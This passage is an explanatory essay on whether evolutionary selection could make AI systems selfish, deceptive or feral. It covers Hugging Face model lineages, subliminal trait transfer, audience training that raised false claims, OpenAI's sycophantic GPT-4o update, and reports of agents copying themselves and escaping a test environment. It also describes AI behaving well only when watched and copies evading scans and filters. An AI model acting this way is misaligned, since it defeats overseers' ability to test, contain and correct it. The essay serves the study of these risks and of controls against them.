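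Nuclear power is their second example. Early critics expected competing operators to cut corners, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste. Boudry attributes this partly to the technology itself but mainly to public fear of radiation, which led to very strict rules. Customers' choices can't have contributed much to this safety directly, because households can't tell from the electricity they receive whether it came from a well-run reactor.

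Hendrycks also uses aviation, but to argue for regulating AI. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years, and credits the government agency that must approve new aircraft before they enter service. He warns that many aviation rules came only after fatal accidents, and wants AI rules in place before accidents happen. The two sides therefore agree more about aviation than their conclusions suggest. Competition is compatible with safety if customers or regulators can recognise danger and penalise companies for it.

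AI could be harder to police in this way. Boudry and Friederich recognise that reactors fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has yet thought of. They reply that wide use will also bring many kinds of testing and regulation, and they see no reason why the combined pressure should favour a drive for dominance. This reasonably answers Hendrycks's specific prediction, but it is less reassuring about other harms.

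If a company buys an AI agent that misleads its customers, the company profits while the customers are harmed. Buyers can then keep choosing the harmful agent for as long as its victims don't notice or can't respond. This problem is smaller in aviation, where passengers are usually among the victims of a crash. A liability law might reduce it for AI by making the buyer pay for the harm.

Governments that compete for power are another kind of selector. Boudry argues that even hostile nations want AI that is powerful and obedient, and have no use for weapons that turn on their makers. Hendrycks's wartime example shows how a government could still end up with such weapons by accepting some risk of disobedience in exchange for speed.

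### Good behaviour as a way to survive selection

Developers, customers and regulators mostly judge AI by what it does rather than by its inner workings, because the weights of a large model are very hard to interpret. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders were normally in the same position. Farmers improved animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But Boudry and Friederich add that breeding sometimes went wrong, and that some new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Their comparison supports the claim that people can avoid breeding for selfishness without understanding the mechanisms involved. It also suggests that they will miss some dangers until someone gets hurt.

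An advanced AI, unlike a potato, might know that it is being tested. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software kept emissions lower during official tests than during ordinary driving. He also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught. An AI that behaves well only when observed could survive selection in the same way.

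In the small model of dishonest assistants, such an AI would have a *d* close to zero, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Hendrycks therefore wants developers to look for deceptive plans inside the network as well. Even this might fail if an agent sincerely believed a harmful plan was safe, because inspectors would find no lie.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation might hide its motives. But they object that using deception to explain how AI becomes selfish threatens to be circular, because an AI would hide selfishness from its developers only if it were already selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, they say, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive without developers noticing and acting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

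Their objection works against anyone who uses deception to explain the first selfish AI, but it is weaker against the claim that deception would help selfishness spread once it existed. Selection never creates the variants it first acts on, as Darwin noted of the fantail pigeon. Hendrycks similarly imagines a large population in which a few agents can already deceive people. Flawed training or a careless instruction might produce those first agents.

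A system doesn't need a selfish motive to start behaving differently under test, as Ofria's programs in Avida showed. But those programs copied themselves, and faster copying always brought them more descendants. The same thing could happen to commercial AI only if hidden bad behaviour kept leading to more copies of a system over many generations and its developers kept missing it.

A single deceptive model could cause a disaster without any such history. Boudry and Friederich leave that possibility open because it wouldn't involve natural selection, and they admit that this distinction would be little comfort to the victims.

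### AI that reproduces outside human control

Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous. If AI systems copied themselves without permission and competed for computing time and money, developers would no longer decide which ones spread. Boudry and Friederich accept that, after many generations of such competition, AI might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. To evolve this way, feral AI would have to copy itself and also have a source of heritable variation, which most computer viruses lack.

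People could also create these conditions on purpose. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army encloses millions of robots in a walled park with a factory. The robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. The army would set the rules of the contest but would not pick the winners, so this would be much closer to blind selection than to breeding.

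However, selection need not become blind if AI systems escape human control. Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own evolution, because they would have no reason to leave it to chance. That is plausible if one system is in charge, or a group that can keep its agreements. But rival systems might each plan carefully and still be unable to stop the most aggressive designs from spreading, just as careful companies may be unable to hold back a careless one.

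The exchange changed both critics' minds a little. Boudry reports that he came to take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich, who had been more worried than Boudry, became less concerned that evolution would produce selfish AI but still feared that AI could lead to disaster in other ways. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and finds it strange that people who worry about AI have paid it so little attention.

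## What populations of real AI models show, 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks and his critics argued by analogy with lions, dogs and airlines, because hardly anyone had measured how AI models inherit traits or which ones leave descendants. Since 2025, researchers have mapped the ancestry of hundreds of thousands of published models and run experiments on how traits pass from one model to another. With this evidence, they can often tell whether a trait spread through copying or training.

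### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face keeps a short structured record of each model's licence, task, languages and, if the developer supplied it, the name of its parent. Laufer and colleagues used the parents' names to build their family trees. They also collected the model cards, which are free-text documentation that about two-thirds of the 1.86 million models have.

They used these texts as a stand-in for DNA. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each model's text, gave more weight to terms that appear in few texts, and scored the match from 0 to 1. They looked only at fine-tuned models, each of which has a single parent. A model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, so they compared only a sample.

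Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Suppose a parent's record has 100 entries and each child's record differs in ten of them. If the changes are random, two siblings will usually differ in nearly twenty entries. If eight of the ten changes are the same in both children, the siblings differ in at most four entries, while each still differs from the parent in ten. Laufer and colleagues therefore concluded that change in these families is fast and directed. Five other versions of the comparison, some based on model cards, showed the same general pattern.

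Part of the resemblance may come from record-keeping. Siblings carry a tag that names the same parent, and the same software often writes their model cards. But the changes in individual traits also have clear directions:

| Trait | Usual direction from parent to child | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to more open ones | 15% of children change licence, and 84% of the changes fit a single ordering |
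| Language | From many languages to a few, mostly English | No single figure |
| Task | From general processing and translation towards classification | 23% change task, and about 95% of the changes fit a single ordering |
| Model card | Shorter and more often automatic | A child's card is about half as long as its parent's |

The licence changes are the most surprising, because some may break the parent model's terms. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Descendants of Gemma models that change licence most often switch to Apache or MIT, which have no such provisions.

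Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect environmental pressure, such as demand for English-language products. That may be right, but the pressure need not work through selection. The study compares parent models with their own children, so these trends belong in the Price equation's transmission term. They don't show whether English-only models, for example, leave more descendants than others.

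The data also leave out much of AI development. They cover only public models whose developers declared a parent, so a company's private models are missing, and two sizes of the same model count as separate families. The records also don't show how a model behaves. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted the test results of 2,934 Hugging Face models. Their predictions correlated better with the real results, by up to 7 to 10 percentage points, when the method took ancestry into account, so related models tend to perform similarly. The family trees themselves are harder to check. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tries to work out from the models which member of a family is the original, but it tests its method on 176 models against the same declared parentage.

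### Which models leave descendants

In a newer survey, most models with usable family links had few or no descendants, while a small minority had very many. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2.56 million models on Hugging Face in February 2026, but only about 685,000 had usable family links. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a later total of more than three million models on the site.

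Wei and colleagues also asked whether new models draw developers away from older ones. For each model, they looked at the derivatives that appeared in the next 90 days. Some built on the new model but not its parent (*X*), some on the parent but not the new model (*Z*), and some on both (*Y*). Their index is:

(*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

If three derivatives build on the new model, two on its parent and one on both, the index is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. A value of 1 means all the derivatives build on the new model alone, and −1 means they all build on its parent alone. Across the 29,286 models that had both a parent and descendants, the average was −0.53. Most new models, even those that eventually had descendants, did not displace their parents.

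The models' traits may explain only some of these large differences in fitness. Larger models had somewhat higher scores, which might mean that developers prefer them. But a model can also attract developers because many others already use it, or because a famous company released it. Wei and colleagues describe the pattern as path dependence, in which an early lead helps a model stay ahead. They also warn that the records omit obvious successions. For example, Hugging Face may show no link between Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its predecessor, Qwen2.

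In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used Laufer and colleagues' data to track one trait, the ability to work with images as well as text. Models with this trait, called vision-language models, were rare in the main open families until late 2024 and then quickly became common. Fine-tuning a text model hardly ever produced one. Only 50 of 22,928 such fine-tunes (0.2%) had a vision-language label, while 1,005 of the 1,526 fine-tunes with a vision-language parent (66%) kept the label.

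Fine-tuning removed the label 521 times and added it only 58 times (in 8 of those 58 cases, the parent was neither a text model nor a vision-language model), so it can't explain the increase. About 60% of vision-language models had no recorded parent, and developers then built heavily on a few of these founders. Because the founders were newcomers, neither selection nor transmission explains how the ability entered these families. But missing records probably inflate the 60%, and many founders may reuse the weights of an older text model without declaring it.

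### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a form of inheritance that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything else. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several of OpenAI's models and in one of the Qwen models.

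They attributed it to the starting weights that teacher and student share. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory that, if two models start from the same weights, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's moved, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. The change that made the teacher prefer cats also slightly altered its choice of numbers. A student with the same starting weights can learn to match those numbers through a similar change, which also gives it the preference for cats.

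The student has inherited a trait that the designers of the training data did not put there, and someone who read every list would see only numbers. The trait passed on through learning rather than selection, since each teacher had a student whether or not the teacher liked cats. Selection could still spread such traits later. If developers often chose one model as a teacher because it was good at mathematics, its other preferences might spread too, just as breeders who selected tumbler pigeons for short beaks also spread a high death rate among chicks.

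But the effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained students with adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged, the preference was transmitted best with medium-sized adapters. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Transmission also depended on the student's instructions. In one experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the student received the same standard opening instruction in training and testing. Without that instruction in testing, the share was only 13%.

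Researchers disagree about whether transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model, the model from which both were fine-tuned. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open family. Students of an OLMo teacher that preferred cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. In their very small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared a base model with their teacher had a stronger preference than any control, compared with 19% when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed. Among the students with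 a stronger preference than any control, the typical increase was 35 percentage points with a shared base model and 0.8 points without one. Unlike Nief and colleagues, Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they retrained all the weights.

A common base model therefore helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Inheritance can also be inexact. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), some students acquired a stronger preference for a colour related to their teacher's favourite than for the favourite itself. Most of these experiments involve harmless tastes in animals, trees and colours, so they are weak evidence about how easily a complicated trait such as dishonesty would pass between large commercial models.

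Developers increasingly use one model to score another's answers, and traits may pass this way too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can acquire a judge's preference from the judge's scores, without seeing any text the judge wrote. The researchers did not detect the effect when they built the judge on a different model.

### Training models to win an audience

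*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to please an audience makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

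They then compared the trained models with the untrained originals on new subjects, where a 50% share of the choices meant a draw. They used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to check the messages for misleading product claims or false information. The table gives the results of the second method.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
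| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were told to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts.

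The results vary more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from versions of Llama trained by different methods. The "increase in sales" refers to a win rate of 56.3%, and the 14% rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Training on an audience's approval often increased dishonesty in these tests, but a model could also win more approval without becoming less honest.

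To check whether the simulated customers were realistic, El and Zou asked people to compare pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This supports the simulation's results on what sells, but the participants only compared descriptions and didn't buy anything. A customer who received the wrong watch case could return it, complain or sue. The experiment left out these penalties, which Boudry and Friederich consider the main reason markets can reward safe products.

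Each model wrote two messages, and training made it more likely to write messages like the winning one. This is selection among messages, much as in Campbell's account of a person who tries out ideas and keeps the best. The models didn't compete with each other, and none left more descendants than another, so there was no selection among models. At that level, learning within each model produced the whole change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation within training to track traits that become more common even though the reward doesn't target them.

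### The flattering GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

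The trait came from training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, is scored on them and becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

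Selection then favoured the new version. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impression. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

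Both kinds of process therefore played a part. Training made the model more flattering, and the decision to release it replaced the old copies with new ones. OpenAI hasn't published measurements showing how much each change in training contributed. Users' ratings were used twice, as part of the training scores and again in the trial before release, so the trial was poorly suited to catching any fault the ratings had caused in training.

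The withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich's view that companies control which models they run. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days and reversed its decision, and the model did not resist. But the case also supports Hendrycks's warning that a product can spread by appearing useful. The flattery was noticeable, and OpenAI had already discussed it as a risk. A fault that users liked and that was slower to show might have lasted much longer.

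### Whether trained models vary enough to evolve

In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) claims that modern AI doesn't naturally have the heritable variation that evolution needs. A single model can't vary by itself, and a group of models tends to become alike if developers train them on the same data towards the same goal. Natural selection also uses up variation, but in living things mutation and sexual reproduction replace it.

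Kruijssen's remedy is to add random changes to the weights of a group of models and let these changes accumulate. He proves that this can't help if the problem stays the same, because with enough data, ordinary training already finds the best model that a given design allows. If the problem changes suddenly and unpredictably, a model trained on the past will make errors after every change, but one of the altered models may happen to suit the new conditions. Kruijssen combines the models' answers, relying more on models that have recently been accurate. In his tests, the altered group supplied the best model after about 80% of the changes in the problem. The method worked best when the models changed about as fast as the problem did. He tested it on artificial data with simple linear models, which are very different from language models.

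He is right about a single model, and his argument fits El and Zou's experiment, which had one model and no population for selection to act on. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, applying the Price equation to populations of finished models and their descendants but not to gradient descent within one training run. It also says its assumptions are more plausible for small experimental populations than for commercial markets.

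The claim is too broad if it covers all published models. Developers on Hugging Face use different data and fine-tune models for many purposes. The resulting differences persist in later generations, as the resemblance within families and the work of Tamura and colleagues show. Variation can still decline. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models move towards the same few choices, such as English. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* adds that when models learn from a limited sample of earlier models' output, rare features can disappear through chance rather than selection, which biologists call genetic drift.

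Kruijssen's description fits a large commercial service better. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it replaced many identical copies with many copies of a new version, so users had little opportunity to spread a less flattering version by choosing it. The remaining variation was mainly in unreleased candidates, rival companies' models and the earlier version, which OpenAI had kept and could therefore restore.

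## Evolvable AI and human–AI units: the disputes of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because the company decided which copies ran. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and colleagues argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people could lose this kind of control over AI, and that evolution would then tend to make it harmful. His coauthors included the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry and Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. Boudry replied in the same journal in July that they had overstated how close the danger was. Other biologists have considered a future in which AI becomes part of human reproduction instead of escaping human control.

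### What would make AI evolvable

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. A component might be an adapter, a piece of code or a prompt (the written instructions a model receives). A learning rule is the procedure that changes the model's weights. Deployment conditions include where a system runs and what it can access. An agent could therefore be evolvable even if its weights never changed, as long as its instructions or tools did.

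Much of this already happens under human control, in the breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some of the central ideas of machine learning.

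The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. A better coding agent may also be better at improving itself, so Müller and colleagues think such systems are moving towards the uncontrolled ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He argues, correctly, that people are doing the selecting, because they chose the two sets of programming problems that largely determine which agents have offspring.

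For the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues rely on digital worlds such as Tierra, where parasites evolved although nobody selected for them. They argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Manipulation doesn't require intelligence, since the rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Replicators can also do harm without hostility, as cyanobacteria did when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms. But Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself, in a world built for copying. It is good evidence of what happens in an ecosystem scenario, but provides little evidence of how likely AI is to enter one.

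### Why design could speed evolution up

Directed variation and inherited learning make AI less like the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, but Müller and colleagues expect these two features to make AI evolve faster than animals do. An agent that learns something useful can write it into the memory, code or weights that its successors inherit, so they don't have to learn it again. Adapters and merging let developers combine improvements from different models. A language model can also search public code and identify which new function might help it survive or spread.

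Müller and colleagues compare this to gene transfer between bacteria, which can acquire resistance to an antibiotic from an unrelated neighbour without waiting for the right mutation. Suppose an agent needs three abilities to spread by itself, and a line of agents takes 100 generations to develop each one. A line working alone needs 300 generations, but three lines that each develop one ability and then exchange code need little more than 100. Müller and colleagues also make a comparison with cancer, which reuses developmental programs already in the body's genome.

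Boudry and Friederich argued that borrowing weakens selection among lines of models. The bacterial comparison suggests that selection can still act on what is borrowed. A resistance gene can become common in several species without any of them displacing the others, and code that helped agents get copied more often could spread through unrelated agents in the same way.

Whether faster change is more dangerous depends on its direction. In the example of the three lines of AI models, redesign worked against selection and outweighed it. If selection favoured agents that were good at obtaining computing time, and agents also rewrote their successors to be better at it, the two effects would add up. Developers who wanted to keep control of their agents would redesign them in the opposite direction.

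### Whether breeding keeps AI under control

Müller and colleagues doubt that the history of domestic animals is very reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have mostly bred for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect people's ability to control an animal's reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape.

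Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance or self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs show that ability can grow without such a desire, but they are poor evidence about the ability to escape, because getting better at chess doesn't help a program do anything else.

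The extended breeder's equation, which covers traits that breeders ignore, makes this part of the dispute measurable. If models with higher test scores also tend to be better at getting around restrictions, selecting for scores will raise both. The covariance between the two traits is about zero for chess programs. It is probably positive for agents that find faults in software, because the same skill can help them break out of a test environment. Selecting for that skill would then make it harder to contain an agent that did something unwanted, even if escape was not one of its goals.

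Müller and colleagues also point out that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify models with published weights, and a model that its maker selected for docility may reach platforms that select for engagement or criminals who select for the ability to attack. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers produced the crop varieties of medieval Europe without a central plan, and their differing tastes made it less likely that every variety would have the same traits. He compares a model bred for addictiveness to a cigarette, which harms people because a company wanted profits.

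That covers engagement well enough, but evading filters is a harder case for him. A spammer might run many slightly different agents and each week copy the ones that a platform hasn't blocked. The spammer controls the copying but needn't know what the survivors have in common. The platform's filter does much of the selecting, and it favours the agents its designers least want.

### The exchange in PNAS

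Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and Müller and colleagues published a reply in July 2026. Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but they disagree about whether current methods are leading to it.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues stand by their warning that tests of behaviour can miss a rare catastrophic failure. Suppose an agent fails badly once in every 100,000 tasks. Testers who give it 10,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers give it ten million tasks, they should expect about 100 failures. Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse.

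In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the risk but again compares developers to dog breeders. The comparison supports his argument only where a single failure does limited damage. A breeder who misjudges one dog can stop breeding from it, but a developer may be running a million copies of a misjudged agent.

Müller and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether AI deception evolved or came from training. Combined with the ability to act, deception gives AI leverage over people, and a system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. That would make the ecosystem scenario possible.

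Boudry denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread if the trick works. He argues that a deployed language model is different because its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. In his view, a model that seems to deceive is continuing a story in a way that fits, much as it will declare undying love in a romance. He adds that companies retrain models that show such behaviour, so it brings the models no benefit.

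Boudry's point about motives is reasonable, but he goes too far in saying that nothing about a model's spread depends on deception. Trial users liked the flattering GPT-4o, and that helped persuade OpenAI to release it. If customers prefer a model that hides its mistakes, deception affects how many copies the operator runs, at least until someone notices. A model can also gain leverage without a motive, since one that is only playing the part of a blackmailer can still send the threat. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

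A disagreement about what a "goal" is underlies this dispute. Boudry distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, temporary targets of software, and thinks people who forecast AI domination conflate the two. He writes that if nobody asks a language model anything, it will sit there until the end of time. One reader replied that this described the chatbots of a year or so earlier, and that agents now pursue goals, though over short periods. But an agent can keep working towards a target for hours without wanting to survive. Evidence against Boudry's view would be an agent that kept protecting itself across unrelated tasks, when doing so didn't help with any of them.

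Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to precaution, citing the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution often ignores the harm of going without a technology. He blames it for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, caused by burning fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced. He also blames it for the suspension of a COVID vaccine over blood clots, which COVID itself caused far more often.

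These examples count against the stronger rule in the reply, that with human society possibly at stake one must act on the worst outcome any expert considers possible. They don't count against the declaration as written, because it calls for cost-effective measures. Boudry accepts a version of precaution for irreversible catastrophes, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. Such a ban would impose little burden, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need to release them. The absolute, centralised control of AI reproduction that Müller and colleagues recommend could be much more burdensome. Depending on how regulators defined reproduction, it might cover millions of ordinary fine-tuned models on Hugging Face.

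The two sides also disagreed about the phrase "Wuhan moment". The original paper asked whether AI was approaching one, and Boudry answered that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood them and that they meant people had known the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to foresee which feral AI would cause trouble.

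### From a copy to a lineage

Müller and colleagues changed their description of the evidence on self-copying between April and July. According to The Brighter Side of News, they acknowledged in their original paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself. In their reply to Boudry, they state that AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly instructed to, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They cite two preprints, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) and *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026).

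The two statements are compatible if "full" self-replication means more than producing a working copy. The copy also needs computing power that somebody pays for, has to keep running when people try to remove it, and must be able to make further copies. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers parts of this process, such as obtaining resources and deploying a copy. Success at separate steps can overstate an agent's ability to complete the whole process. An agent that managed each of five consecutive steps 80% of the time would complete all five only about a third of the time, even with nobody trying to stop it.

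*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a biologist's essay, distinguishes a program that improves itself from one that replicates. It argues that computers could evolve into humanity's successors only if they replicated without human help and kept getting better at replicating.

A calculation borrowed from epidemiology shows why that second condition matters. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent escape, and each makes 0.8 working copies on average before someone deletes it. If all the copies are identical, the next generations number 800, 640, 512 and so on, and the lineage dies out after about 5,000 copies in all. But if a few copies carry a heritable change that raises their average to 1.2, their descendants can keep multiplying after the others have died out.

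Computers copy weights almost perfectly, so random errors are an unlikely source of these changes. An agent's instructions, memory and tools change much more easily than its weights. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) describe Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. If such an agent could also copy itself along with those changes, it would have both replication and heritable variation. Müller and colleagues don't claim that this has happened. They describe the self-copying seen so far as allowing a transition to the ecosystem scenario, not as a result of evolution.

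Another reader of Boudry thought events had already made his argument out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which the reader saw as self-preservation and replication in practice. The agents did act outside their developers' control and don't fit Boudry's picture of a model waiting for input. But a break-in isn't reproduction, and evidence of a feral lineage would be copies that outlasted the attack and passed on changes that helped them make more copies.

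### If AI became feral

Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI will probably escape at some point, by accident or through malice. He also agrees with Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect attempts to remove it would select for the variants that survive, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million feral copies include 100 that are good at hiding. A scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the hidden ones, which leaves about 10,000 ordinary copies and 90 hidden ones. After two more scans, with no growth in between, about one ordinary copy and 73 hidden ones remain. The scans have deleted nearly every copy, but if the survivors multiply, the same scan will delete only about a tenth of the new population. This is why Müller and colleagues want control over reproduction to be complete.

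Boudry expects a long arms race that neither side finally loses. He argues that defenders have contained computer viruses for decades, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that people would have obedient AI to help them fight feral AI. The record with computer viruses is only moderately reassuring, because most of them don't inherit useful changes and so can't adapt without a programmer. The comparison with parasites holds as long as feral AI needs people to supply electricity and repair machines. It would be weaker for AI that could maintain itself and only competed with people for resources, and Boudry notes that early humans drove several large animals to extinction.

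AI's starting point would matter too. A reader of his essay pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred, and that they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI that escaped tomorrow would begin with the habits its developers had trained into it. How long it kept them would depend on how quickly it changed and whether those habits hindered it from copying itself.

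### Controls and thresholds

The controls that Müller and colleagues propose correspond roughly to the conditions for natural selection. They would limit replication by requiring a person to approve any step by which an AI deploys or hosts itself. They would control heredity by having reviewers treat adapters and merged models as genetic material and record where they came from. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage and so change what selection favours. They also propose licences, staged releases, audits and human override.

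Rana and Singh, who work in Indian medical research, think regulators can't apply the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until someone says how to recognise it. They propose that assessors examine five properties of the whole system around a model:

| Property | What assessors would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system can start new copies or instances of itself |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist |
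| Variation | The system can change through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or new tools |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, sales, survival or evasion affect which versions continue |
| Access | The system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures |

Many ordinary commercial agents already have the last four. They keep memories, receive updates, compete for customers and use browsers. Autonomous replication would therefore best distinguish a new danger from normal business, and several of Rana and Singh's release conditions concern it. An agent could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to sign every variant and be able to revoke it. They would also have to confirm through testing before release that people could still shut the system down in unfamiliar situations, and keep lineage records to trace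 a dangerous adapter through all the agents that had inherited it.

Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but mostly list prohibitions. They don't specify how much of each of the five properties is too much, or how the properties combine. One possible threshold is the average number of working copies that each copy leaves, since a lineage can grow only if that number stays above one. Testers could estimate it in a closed network, although the estimate might not hold outside.

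### AI as part of a human lineage

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a new "major transition" in evolution, a concept that Szathmáry and the British biologist John Maynard Smith made famous in a 1995 book. These transitions change how life stores and passes on information or join separate units into larger ones, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Müller and colleagues see early signs of another in new ways for AI models to inherit parts from one another and in teams of agents that work as a unit. They also say two things are missing, since people still maintain the machines and rules about deployment still prevent open-ended evolution.

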